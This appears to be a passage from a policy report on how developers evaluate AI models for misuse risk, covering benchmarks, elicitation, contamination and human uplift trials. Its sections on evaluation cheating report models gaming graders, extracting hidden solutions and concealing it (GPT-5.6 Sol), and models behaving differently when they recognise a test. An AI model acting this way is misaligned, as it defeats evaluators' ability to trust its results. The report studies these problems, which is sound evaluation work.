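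These reference points quickly become outdated. Hong and colleagues ran their trial between June and August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Its results can serve as the "model A" side of a comparison only if the other model is no more capable than those of mid-2025.

### Whether benchmark scores predict anything beyond the benchmark

All of these inferences assume that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Researchers call this property construct validity, a term from psychology, where researchers cannot observe traits such as personality directly. Bean and colleagues define it as the degree to which a benchmark score supports claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. In their example, a school mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

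In one review, 29 experts assessed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models, selected from 46,114 articles from six leading AI conferences. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) presented any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, which is troubling for methods like the comparison of models A and B. The review covers articles up to 2024 and benchmarks of all kinds, few of which developers would use to measure misuse. It is evidence that designers often fail to justify their tests, but not that the scores are misleading.

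The trial by Hong and colleagues gives more direct evidence on whether benchmark scores predict success in the laboratory. They chose the AI models for their performance on relevant biology benchmarks, in a field where leading models had outscored experts. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. The assessors who judged the laboratory work did not know which group each participant was in. On this measure, the models gave no detectable advantage despite their high benchmark scores.

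The models may still have helped, because so few people finished that the result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling (a risk ratio between 0.24 and 2.62). The group with AI models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI models and 55.3% without them, narrowly short of statistical significance. When the researchers later combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. More participants with AI models also reached 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked.

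The participants' conversations with the models help explain the uneven results. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For molecular cloning, they often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used the models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

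Novices gained far more when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI models on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often scored higher still on their own, so the novices were not getting all the help available. The two experiments used different tasks and people, so their results can't be compared precisely, but together they suggest that a model's own score can overstate what a novice gains from it, and that gains on written problems can overstate gains in a laboratory.

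When a test is meant to rule out danger, overstating the risk is safer than understating it, because the result is unnecessary further testing rather than a dangerous release. But a narrow test can understate the risk. A benchmark made up only of DNA sequence problems would have given the models in the trial low scores and missed their apparent help with growing cells. The U.S. AI Safety Institute similarly says that in hacking, a model's skill at finding memory errors may be weak evidence about its skill at finding design flaws in login systems.

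Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of any single bad one, but it does not solve this problem. Kearns, a co-author of the 445-benchmark review, developed a statistical model that estimates underlying abilities from a large collection of scores. It was more accurate than an earlier method at predicting results on benchmarks it had not been fitted to. He also found that existing techniques often extract a "capability" that is little more than a stand-in for the AI model's size. He judged success by how well the estimates predicted further benchmark scores, so his work does not show whether any of them would predict what people can do in a laboratory.

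Hong and colleagues' trial cannot answer that either, because it compared using a group of high-scoring models with using no model. Clearing model B requires knowing whether higher-scoring models help people more than lower-scoring ones. To find out, researchers would have to run the same laboratory study with several models of different ability.

The institute suggests letting laboratory studies guide the design of cheaper tests. A company that runs a laboratory study every year could write benchmark questions about the abilities that proved critical in it, and use them to check new models between studies. After the 2025 trial, such questions would probably concentrate on the cloning problems that the models got wrong. Once new models learned to solve those problems, the questions would no longer be informative, and the company would need another laboratory study to find out what still held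 novices back.

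## Running capability evaluations before deployment

Practice 4.1 covers the tests a developer runs on a model before releasing it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends running them during training, after training, and once the model is part of a product. Tests during training give the earliest warning, while the developer can still change its plans. Tests after training measure the model the developer might release. Tests of the product catch abilities the model gains when combined with other tools. In the invoice fraud example, a model that only writes text would help with the emails, but with web search and an email account it could also find the employees and answer their questions.

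Under the guidance, developers move from cheap tests to costly ones at each point if the first results are inconclusive or worrying. The institute does not define "inconclusive", so a developer would do well to write down in advance which scores will trigger the next test. A company close to a launch has a motive to interpret an ambiguous score as reassuring. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes this kind of advance commitment, called preregistration, as best practice. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States.

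NIST also suggests that developers record the tasks they used for each threat profile, along with the results and a representative part of the data. They should describe each method in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, including the prompts, the settings and any AI model that graded the answers. They should also explain how the results relate to the misuse in question and what remains uncertain.

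Even those details may not be enough to reproduce a score. The International Network advises evaluators to record the versions of the model and the test code, as well as the company that ran the model, because two companies can serve the same model with different capabilities. For example, one may have compressed the model's parameters to save money or limited how much text it can process at once.

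### Getting the model's best performance

A model's score depends partly on how hard the evaluator works to get good answers from it. Researchers call this work elicitation. Practice 4.1 advises developers to maximise performance, since a serious attacker would try to do the same. They have several ways to do it:

- rewrite the prompt, for example to make the task clearer;
- supply tools that a human expert would use, such as a debugger for hacking tasks or gene-analysis software for biology;
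- improve the agent software, or "scaffold", which lets the model run a tool, read the result and decide what to do next;
- fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task;
- allow more computing time, so that the model can reason for longer or make more attempts.

Evaluators also have to account for refusals when eliciting capabilities. An automated test will probably count a refusal as a failure, even though the model may be able to answer and an attacker may be able to get it to do so. The International Network therefore asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and which methods they used to get past them. For its June tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, received a "railfree" version as well as the final one.

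Poor elicitation can make a model seem much less capable than it is. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports solving 95% of a set of hacking puzzles at secondary-school level by using prompting, tools and repeated attempts. Two earlier teams had reported 29% and 72% on the same set. The teams did not all use the same models, so elicitation does not explain the whole difference, but the first score was far below what was achieved within a year. In biology, the U.S. AI Safety Institute reports that models in joint American and British pilot studies did better on DNA and protein problems when they could run code and use specialised software. The International Network also cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which success rates on cyber tasks rose with larger budgets.

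The second draft's cyber appendix describes elicitation as a cycle. Evaluators try different prompts and agent software on a development set of practice tasks, then read the transcripts to find out why the model failed. For example, if the model kept trying to use a missing program, they install it and mention it in the prompt. Once they have chosen the best setup, they run it on a separate test set and report only that score.

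The separation matters because the best of many arrangements may score well partly by chance. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. Chance alone typically moves each score by about seven percentage points in either direction. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 63% on average. On new tasks, that prompt would score about 50%.

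As a starting point, the International Network suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. With 100 tasks, that could leave 22 for the final score, so each would account for more than four points. The network accepts that the absolute number of tasks matters more than the percentages. A developer with a small set of expensive tasks must choose between tuning thoroughly and measuring the result precisely.

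Even careful evaluators have less time to test a model than attackers will have after its release, when thousands of people experiment with it, build software around it and share what works. Practice 4.1 advises developers to account for any gap between their own effort and what a threat actor could apply. The cyber appendix suggests estimating how much performance will improve after release, and assuming a larger gain if the model works so differently from its predecessors that existing agent software may not suit it. The institute provides no method for calculating the gain and acknowledges that the field needs better methods. The record of earlier models is probably the most useful evidence. If scores on comparable tests rose by 20 points in the year after each of the last three releases, a developer has little reason to assume that the next model's scores will not rise.

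### Attempts and budgets

A success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. If a model succeeds on 5% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = about 92%

Evaluators call this measure "pass@k", where k is the number of attempts. The table gives it for two success rates.

| Attempts | 5% success on each | 1% success on each |
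|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

One developer could report 5% and another 92% for the same model on the same task, and both would be correct. Which figure is relevant depends on the threat profile. The U.S. AI Safety Institute contrasts an attacker who debugs an attack program on his own computer, and can fail as often as he likes, with one who uses it against a closely monitored system. If every failed attempt carries a 10% chance of detection that ends the attack, the second attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

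0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) = about 34%

however many attempts he is prepared to make.

To benefit from repeated attempts, an attacker must also be able to recognise a success. An attacker can tell at once whether a program has opened a locked server. Fifty different laboratory protocols, of which two or three would work, are much less useful to a novice who cannot tell which are right and would need weeks to try each. NIST therefore limits taking the best of several attempts to tasks where the evaluator can verify success, and mentions a majority vote as another way to combine attempts. A vote helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any other, so it would not help a model that is right 5% of the time and usually makes the same mistake.

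The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. A model might average 5% because it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest. Fifty attempts at each task would then still solve only 5% of the tasks. To detect this, an evaluator has to run each task several times and report the results for each task separately.

In the cyber appendix, the institute suggests recording or controlling the cost of a test, because attempts cost money. At $2 an attempt, a model with a 5% success rate needs $40 on average for each success, which is trivial for a criminal group that expects to steal $50,000. An evaluator who stopped after ten attempts instead of 50 would save $80 but would see no success 60% of the time. The institute also suggests equalising the cost, where appropriate, when comparing models, since a cheap model may match an expensive one if it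 is given more attempts.

### When the model has seen the answers

Contamination occurs when a model has had access to a test's questions or answers. Much of a model's training data comes from the public internet, where people also publish benchmarks and discuss their solutions. A contaminated score overstates how well the model would do on a new problem, because part of the score comes from memorization. Practice 4.1 advises developers to avoid overlap between training and test data, and to measure any that remains.

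The simplest way for a developer to check its training data for test material is to search for long sequences of words that also appear in the test. Some benchmark files also contain a "canary string", a unique series of characters that developers can use to find the material and exclude it. Neither method reliably catches a translated question, a paraphrase or a forum post that explains the answer in other words.

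The next step is to estimate how much the overlap changed the score. Suppose a developer finds 300 of a test's 1,000 questions in the training data. The model answers 80% of those correctly and 50% of the other 700, for an overall score of 59%. If the two groups are equally hard, 50% is the better estimate of how the model would do on new questions. The groups may differ in difficulty, though, since older, easier questions have had more time to spread. Outside evaluators, who rarely see the training data, can write new questions of similar difficulty and check whether the model does worse on them than on the public ones.

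Keeping the questions secret prevents most of the problem. In 2026, NIST launched an evaluation programme that withholds its test data from models and will first evaluate those that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But secrecy makes results harder to reproduce. In Practice 4.1, NIST suggests documenting a representative part of each dataset, but anything a developer publishes may end up in the next model's training data. As a compromise, NIST has suggested that benchmark developers could share solutions to test problems only on request.

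An inflated score on a screening test only leads to more testing, but in a comparison like that of models A and B, contamination of model A can hide how dangerous B is.

A model can also find the answers during the test. According to the cyber appendix, an agent with internet access may look up descriptions of known vulnerabilities or published solutions to puzzles. This can happen even with a benchmark written after the model's release, and searching the training data cannot prevent it.

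### Models that exploit the scoring

Looking up an answer is one form of what Hamin and Edelman call evaluation cheating. They work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI Safety Institute's successor, and published their findings in November 2025. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that invalidates the score. The definition does not require intent to deceive. The second draft covers looking up answers but barely covers their other category, "grader gaming", in which a model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task.

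CAISI searched the records of its own past tests for both. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that there were too many transcripts for people to read, so CAISI gave other AI models a marking guide with examples of cheating for each benchmark. People then checked the successful cases. The percentages are minimums, since the search may have missed some cases.

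| Benchmark | How the model cheated | Share of test records |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code just to pass the test | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known vulnerabilities) | Crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

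In one case, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially written request that would trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it overwhelmed the server with an endless stream of random data. The scoring program checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so it recorded a success. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* adds that failed attempts to cheat were much more common. For instance, every model tried to guess the flag in at least one Cybench puzzle, but none guessed correctly.

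These rates barely affected most scores. By June 2026 the problem was much worse for at least one model. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and then tried to conceal what it had done.

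METR tried to measure GPT-5.6's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. R&D World reports that the result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

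| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before METR could publish it, a condition that would matter more if the result had been flattering.

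Counting every instance of cheating as a failure may underestimate misuse risk. A criminal who wants a server offline does not care whether the model used the intended vulnerability, so the stream of random data would have worked for him. A model that finds bugs in its test environment has also shown some skill at finding bugs. But copying a published solution gives little indication of what the model could do against a target with no published solution. Evaluators should therefore ask whether each trick would work for the actor in the threat profile.

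Hamin and Edelman recommend reviewing transcripts, closing loopholes and stating in the prompt what the model may and may not do. Closing a loophole and running the task again is better than any rule for scoring the old attempt, because it tests whether the model can do the task without the loophole. Repeating the test takes more time and resources, and a capable model may find another loophole. A developer that cannot repeat the tests can still report the score under each rule, as METR did, so that readers know how much the score depends on the rule.

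### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests that it is being tested. Such cues might include an unrealistically tidy company network, a fictional name or a familiar question format. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and the second draft does not discuss it. The International Network warns that it could prevent results from holding outside the test, because real users' requests are unlikely to contain the same cues.

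In tests for misuse, the worry is that a model will do worse when it recognises the test, because it refuses more often or holds back for some other reason. The developer would then take a failure as evidence that the model lacks an ability it would show to a real attacker.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a reviewer can search transcripts for remarks about being tested. This search can miss cases. The International Network warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so, and that measuring this unstated awareness remains an open research problem. In a hypothetical example, a model succeeds at a task 90% of the time when it does not recognise a test and 30% of the time when it does. It recognises the test in 50 of 100 runs but mentions this in only 20 of them. Excluding those 20 runs would raise the expected success rate from 60% to 67.5%, still well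 below the 90% rate for runs in which the model does not recognise the test.

| Runs the evaluator counts | Successes | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60 | 60% |
| The 80 without any mention of a test | 54 | 68% |
| The 50 in which the model did not recognise the test | 45 | 90% |

Only the last row gives the figure that matters for misuse, and the evaluator cannot identify those 50 runs. Removing the 20 obvious cases closes eight percentage points of the 30-point gap.

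The International Network recommends reporting any awareness of being tested that a model expresses, along with its likely effect on the results. Evaluators can also remove artificial details from their tasks or compare the scores with how people use similar models, a comparison Practice 4.1 already recommends for other reasons. If a model does noticeably better in ordinary use than in tests of the same skill, the developer should doubt its low scores on dangerous tasks. The comparison will not help much with a skill that has few legitimate uses.

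### NIST's later guidance on benchmarks

NIST has since drafted more detailed advice on automated tests, NIST AI 800-2. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The draft is voluntary, like NIST AI 800-1, but it is written for the technical staff who run tests at AI developers, companies that use AI, and outside evaluators. It covers benchmarks of language models and agents for any purpose. Its three parts deal with choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

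For a developer following Practice 4.1, the NIST AI 800-2 draft mainly adds detail on the work between choosing a test and reporting a score. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes practices for designing the test procedure, tracking results, finding errors in the test itself and limiting claims to what the evidence supports. The draft also encourages evaluators to consider releasing results for individual questions as well as averages, and treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Outsiders could use those records to check for cheating or for a model that fails the same tasks every time. NIST covers the statistics of benchmark scores in a separate report, NIST AI 800-3.

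The draft treats comparability and performance optimisation, its term for elicitation, as separate design principles, and they can conflict. Giving every model the same prompt looks fair, but the prompt may suit one model and not another. The International Network, whose guidance builds on the draft, resolves this by grading all answers the same way but letting prompts and settings vary when the aim is to find out what each model can do. That aim fits Practice 4.1, since an attacker would choose whatever prompt worked best on their model.

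The Princeton researchers objected that the draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They had evaluated 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that the same agent often succeeded on one run and failed on the next under identical conditions. Between early 2024 and late 2025, reliability had improved only marginally while accuracy rose steadily.

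The argument for repeated runs is mainly about businesses that need an agent to work every time, but repeated runs are at least as important for measuring misuse. A company would not let an agent handle refunds if it succeeded only 70% of the time. But an unreliable model may be good enough for an attacker who can check the result and try again, because he needs it to succeed only once.

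## Uplift studies: comparing people with and without the model

Benchmarks and agent tests score what a model produces. In many threat profiles a person does the work with the model's help, so the developer needs to know what that person would achieve. Developers can estimate this by asking specialists how useful the model's answers would be. The U.S. AI Safety Institute considers that a good way to spot possible risks, but it considers uplift studies, which compare people with and without the model, generally more reliable.

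Specialists can misjudge an answer because they would not be the ones using it. A virologist who reads a procedure with one wrong step will probably correct it without much thought, while a novice may follow the wrong step or may never have known to ask for the procedure. But an explanation that looks elementary to a virologist may be what the novice was missing.

People who have not used a model for a task can also misjudge how much it would help. Between the second and eighth weeks of the 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices who had only the internet became more convinced that AI models would have helped them, while those who had the models became less convinced that the models were helping.

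The institute describes three kinds of uplift study for chemical and biological misuse:

- computer-based tasks, such as analysing data or finding information online;
- end-to-end planning, in which participants work through every stage of an attack without doing anything physical;
- laboratory work, in which they carry out the procedures, preferably on a harmless substitute.

Zhang's experiment with novices used computer-based problems. On three of the four problem sets with expert results, novices with AI models outscored experts who had only the internet. A planning study covers more of the attack but doesn't show whether the plan would work. A laboratory study shows whether people can carry out a procedure, but it costs much more and usually covers only part of the attack.

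### Choosing the participants and the conditions

Participants' expertise should match that of the actor in the threat profile. A model that gives a trained biologist no new information could still help a student a great deal, while answers that require a lot of background knowledge might help only the biologist. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also notes that the size of the uplift may depend on what users already know. The institute recommends measuring participants' skills with a preliminary test instead of asking them to rate themselves. If one group had more people with steady hands, researchers could mistake that advantage for an effect of the model.

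Participants also need time to practise with the model. An attacker could spend months learning how to get good answers from it, so a study that gave participants ten minutes to practise would partly measure their inexperience.

The two groups should not share information. When someone with the model passes on an answer, the comparison group does better and the uplift looks smaller than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, lists other ways AI help can reach the comparison group. For example, participants may use commercial models at home, and search engines increasingly include AI answers in their results. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task without a model and 30% with one. If a quarter of the comparison group gets the full benefit of a model, its success rate rises to 15%, and the measured gain falls from 20 percentage points to 15.

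*STREAM (ChemBio)* also warns that incentives can greatly change performance. Participants who are paid the same regardless of their results may give up long before a committed attacker would.

How much time participants should get depends on the question being studied. To compare novices with experts, researchers should allow enough time to finish the task reasonably well. To imitate an attack, they should allow roughly as much time as the attacker would have. If the task would take weeks but participants have only a few hours, researchers should make the task smaller. Laboratory studies should also allow several attempts, because people typically improve considerably after their first failures. With only one attempt, most participants might fail because of beginners' mistakes that they would have corrected the next day.

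Researchers can run an open-ended study, in which participants receive a goal and have to find their own method, or a protocol-based study, in which they receive a procedure containing deliberate errors. The protocol-based study tests whether the model helps participants find and fix those errors. NIST also suggests trying teams of two or three, since their results may differ from those of individuals.

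### Choosing the measures and the sample size

The institute suggests measuring speed, confidence and motivation as well as counting who finished, because the count alone can miss important changes. Someone who works faster can make more attempts before running out of money or patience. Confidence matters because a person who expects to fail may never try, and the institute lists the perceived difficulty of an attack among the barriers to attempting it.

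An average can also obscure large gains by a few people. Suppose everyone in a comparison group of 50 scores 3 out of 10. In the group with the model, 48 people also score 3, but two score 10. The average rises only to 3.28, even though the model may have taken two people from near-certain failure to success. The institute therefore advises looking closely at the highest performers. Some of them might have done just as well without the model, so researchers should compare them with the best of the other group and read their transcripts.

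The institute says a study generally needs enough people to "rule out concerning effect sizes" and to estimate improvements with clear error bounds. This requires the developer to decide beforehand how much uplift would be concerning. The study is reassuring only if the upper end of its range of plausible results is below that level. The institute suggests that developers disclose their sample-size calculations, how they selected participants, how much time participants had and how they kept the groups apart.

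*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues, after trial runs with volunteers, that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies. It favours a detailed description of how AI changes what people do, partly because regulators and designers do not currently need a single go or no-go answer. That is a good argument for studying behaviour closely, which a small study can do well. But a developer about to release a model does face a go or no-go decision, and a detailed description of ten people doesn't show how large an effect the study might have missed.

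### Two planning studies from 2024

The second draft cites two early studies that compared people with and without AI models. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise by the research organisation RAND in which teams played attackers. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), people worked alone on separate research questions.

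| | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 teams of three researchers, plus three extra teams | 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students |
| Comparison | Internet only (4 teams) or internet with one of two AI models (8 teams) | Internet only or internet with GPT-4, half of each group |
| Task | Write a plan for an attack in one of four scenarios | Answer five questions, one for each stage of an attack |
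| Time | Up to 80 hours each, over seven weeks | One session of up to five hours |
| Main score | Viability of the plan, from 1 to 9 | Accuracy of the answers, from 1 to 10 |
| Average change with AI | −0.22 | +0.88 for experts, +0.25 for students |

In the RAND exercise, eight specialists scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility. The viability score was the geometric mean of the two, so a plan that was strong on one and very weak on the other scored lower than it would have with an ordinary average. Scores of 9 and 1, for example, give a viability of 3 rather than 5. The difference between teams with and without AI was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), meaning that chance alone would often produce a gap at least as large.

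The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better with a model. At the upper end, the average score would have risen only from 3.5 to 4.3, and a plan scoring 4 on RAND's scale still has multiple flaws. For a small study, this result is fairly informative about the average team, but much less so about what the models could do without safeguards, because one model refused so many questions that its teams went back to searching the internet.

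Individual teams' scores also differed far more than the group averages did. Two extra teams had an AI model but little experience of either biology or AI, and their plans came last and third from last out of 15. Another extra team, skilled at getting around AI safeguards, came first. Mouton and colleagues attribute its biological score mainly to its members' careful reading of published research. Only four specialists scored that team's plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

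OpenAI called its result at most a "mild uplift". It measured accuracy, completeness, innovation, time and perceived difficulty on five tasks for two groups of participants, for 50 comparisons in all. With the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce two or three apparently significant results. The standard correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.1% here. None of OpenAI's differences was significant after correction, but the company noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison.

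The correction reduces false alarms, but OpenAI pointed out that missing a risk may be much worse than raising a false alarm when the purpose is to detect danger. The company also treated an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as a level of possible concern. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every question, but those differences were not significant either.

The experts may have gained more than the students because they knew what to ask or because they used a different version of GPT-4. Their version answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. Neither group could use the model's browsing or data analysis tools.

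Walsh (2024) argued that neither study was conclusive and that both were more useful as guides to further research. One gap was physical work, since participants could score highly in either study without entering a laboratory.

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer, or lasted only a short time. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people for an eight-week trial, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly divided them into two groups, using NIST's public source of random numbers. The groups worked in separate spaces for 39 four-hour sessions, on computers supplied by the researchers.

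The conditions followed much of the second draft's advice. All participants had four hours of training in using AI models before they were randomly assigned to groups. They received goals but no instructions, had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. They received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 people in that group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

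The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. This made the trial a better test of what the models could contribute than the RAND exercise, in which the models refused some requests.

The group with AI models was no more likely to complete all three core tasks, which was the main measure (5.2% against 6.6%), but on average its members succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the others (p = 0.025). That result deserves some caution because it leaves out the people who dropped out, and because the researchers made several comparisons and chose not to correct for this.

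The researchers' combined estimate was that AI models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is a reasonable best estimate but weaker evidence than a significant result on the measure they had chosen in advance.

Participants with AI models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Watching someone handle cells may teach a novice more than reading a description of it. The researchers also suggest that four hours of training may not have been enough for people to learn to use the models effectively. If so, an attacker with more practice could gain more than these novices did.

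The trial differed from a real attack in several ways. Unlike an attacker, participants could not study outside the sessions. They did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous procedure, and some tasks were simpler than the real work. The opening exercise in measuring small volumes of liquid could have served as the preliminary skills test that the institute recommends, but participants took it after the random assignment, when one group already had AI help. The funders, who included the industry's Frontier Model Forum, advised on the design but had no authority over it.

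### How large an effect the trial could have detected

A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Hong and colleagues aimed for 90% power. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the same two groups. The tasks proved much harder than either forecast assumed, and so few people in either group finished them that the trial had far less power than planned.

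A standard formula gives the approximate number of people needed in each group for 80% power and a two-sided 5% significance test:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. With p₁ at the trial's 6.6%, the results are:

| Success rate with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 1,030 |
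| 13.2% (double) | About 320 |
| 22% | About 77 |
| 30% | About 39 |

With groups of 76 and 77, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the models raised the completion rate from 6.6% to roughly 22%, or from five people to about 17. The formula is only approximate when so few people succeed. The researchers calculated somewhat better chances of detection, partly because they tested only for an improvement. They estimated a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI models doubled the odds of completion, raising the rate to about 12.4%, and a 73% chance if the models tripled the odds, raising it to about 17.5%.

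If the models really had doubled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect almost two times in three. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not rule out uplift, because data compatible with no effect may be equally compatible with a dangerous one.

The confidence interval is more useful to a developer. Its upper end was 2.62 times the internet group's completion rate, so a developer that had set a tripling as its level of concern could have taken some reassurance from the trial, at least for these people and these models, although the trial could not rule out a doubling.

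Recruiting 640 people for an eight-week laboratory study is rarely practical. Large studies of dangerous information also raise safety concerns. OpenAI limited its sample partly because every new participant learns something about creating biological threats. It also based each task on a different agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into a complete method.

Researchers can get more information from the same number of people by choosing moderately difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies to gauge difficulty, or longer trials so that more people have time to finish. They also tracked how far each person got, and by that measure the probability that AI models helped ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks after the opening exercise. Partial progress is easier to detect but harder to interpret, because someone who stops one step before the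 end has produced nothing harmful but may be closer to succeeding next time.

### Developers' own studies

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of human uplift from 2023 to 2026, including several by Anthropic. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In 2024, Anthropic found no significant uplift in a trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts. In 2025, it found no evidence of uplift in a laboratory study with eight people. A later trial gave uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.

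The laboratory result is weak evidence about whether the model was safe. If eight people are split evenly into two groups and each either passes or fails, an exact test reaches significance only when all four people with the model pass and all four without it fail. The two ratios are more worrying, but the comparison gives only descriptive statistics for them, with no test or interval to show how much of the difference could be due to chance. The two ratios and the 1.4 from the laboratory trial also do not all measure the same thing, so they are not directly comparable.

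*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed. The word "uplift" can prejudge the result because it suggests that people do better with a model, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label. People with AI models scored slightly lower than those without them in the RAND exercise and on the main measure of the laboratory trial.

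### Results that arrive after the next model

Uplift studies take so long that their results usually describe old models. RAND and OpenAI both published results in January 2024 for models from the middle of 2023. Hong and colleagues took almost eight months from the start of their trial to publication. They gave participants new models as companies released them, but GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. The results mostly describe models that were available in June 2025, which were more than 15 months old by October 2026.

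The delay matters more for reassuring results than for worrying ones, because a more capable successor will probably keep the old model's dangerous abilities but may not have its weaknesses. Hong and colleagues point to newer biology systems that make fewer of the errors in analysing genetic sequences that limited the models in their trial. They warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

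A developer could start a study on a partly trained version of its model, so that results are ready nearer the release date. But the final version might be better, and the developer would need cheaper tests to estimate by how much. The developer could also keep a laboratory, a set of tasks and a pool of volunteers ready for the next model. That would shorten the preparation but not the trial itself, which might last eight weeks.

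The comparison group goes out of date too. To measure what a new model adds to last year's, a study needs a comparison group that uses the older models. The difference between the groups will often be smaller than the difference between people using AI and people using only the internet. If 15% of people succeeded with last year's model and 20% with the new one, the study would need about 900 people in each group by the same formula, nearly 12 times as many as in the largest laboratory trial so far.

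## Measuring chemical and biological misuse risk

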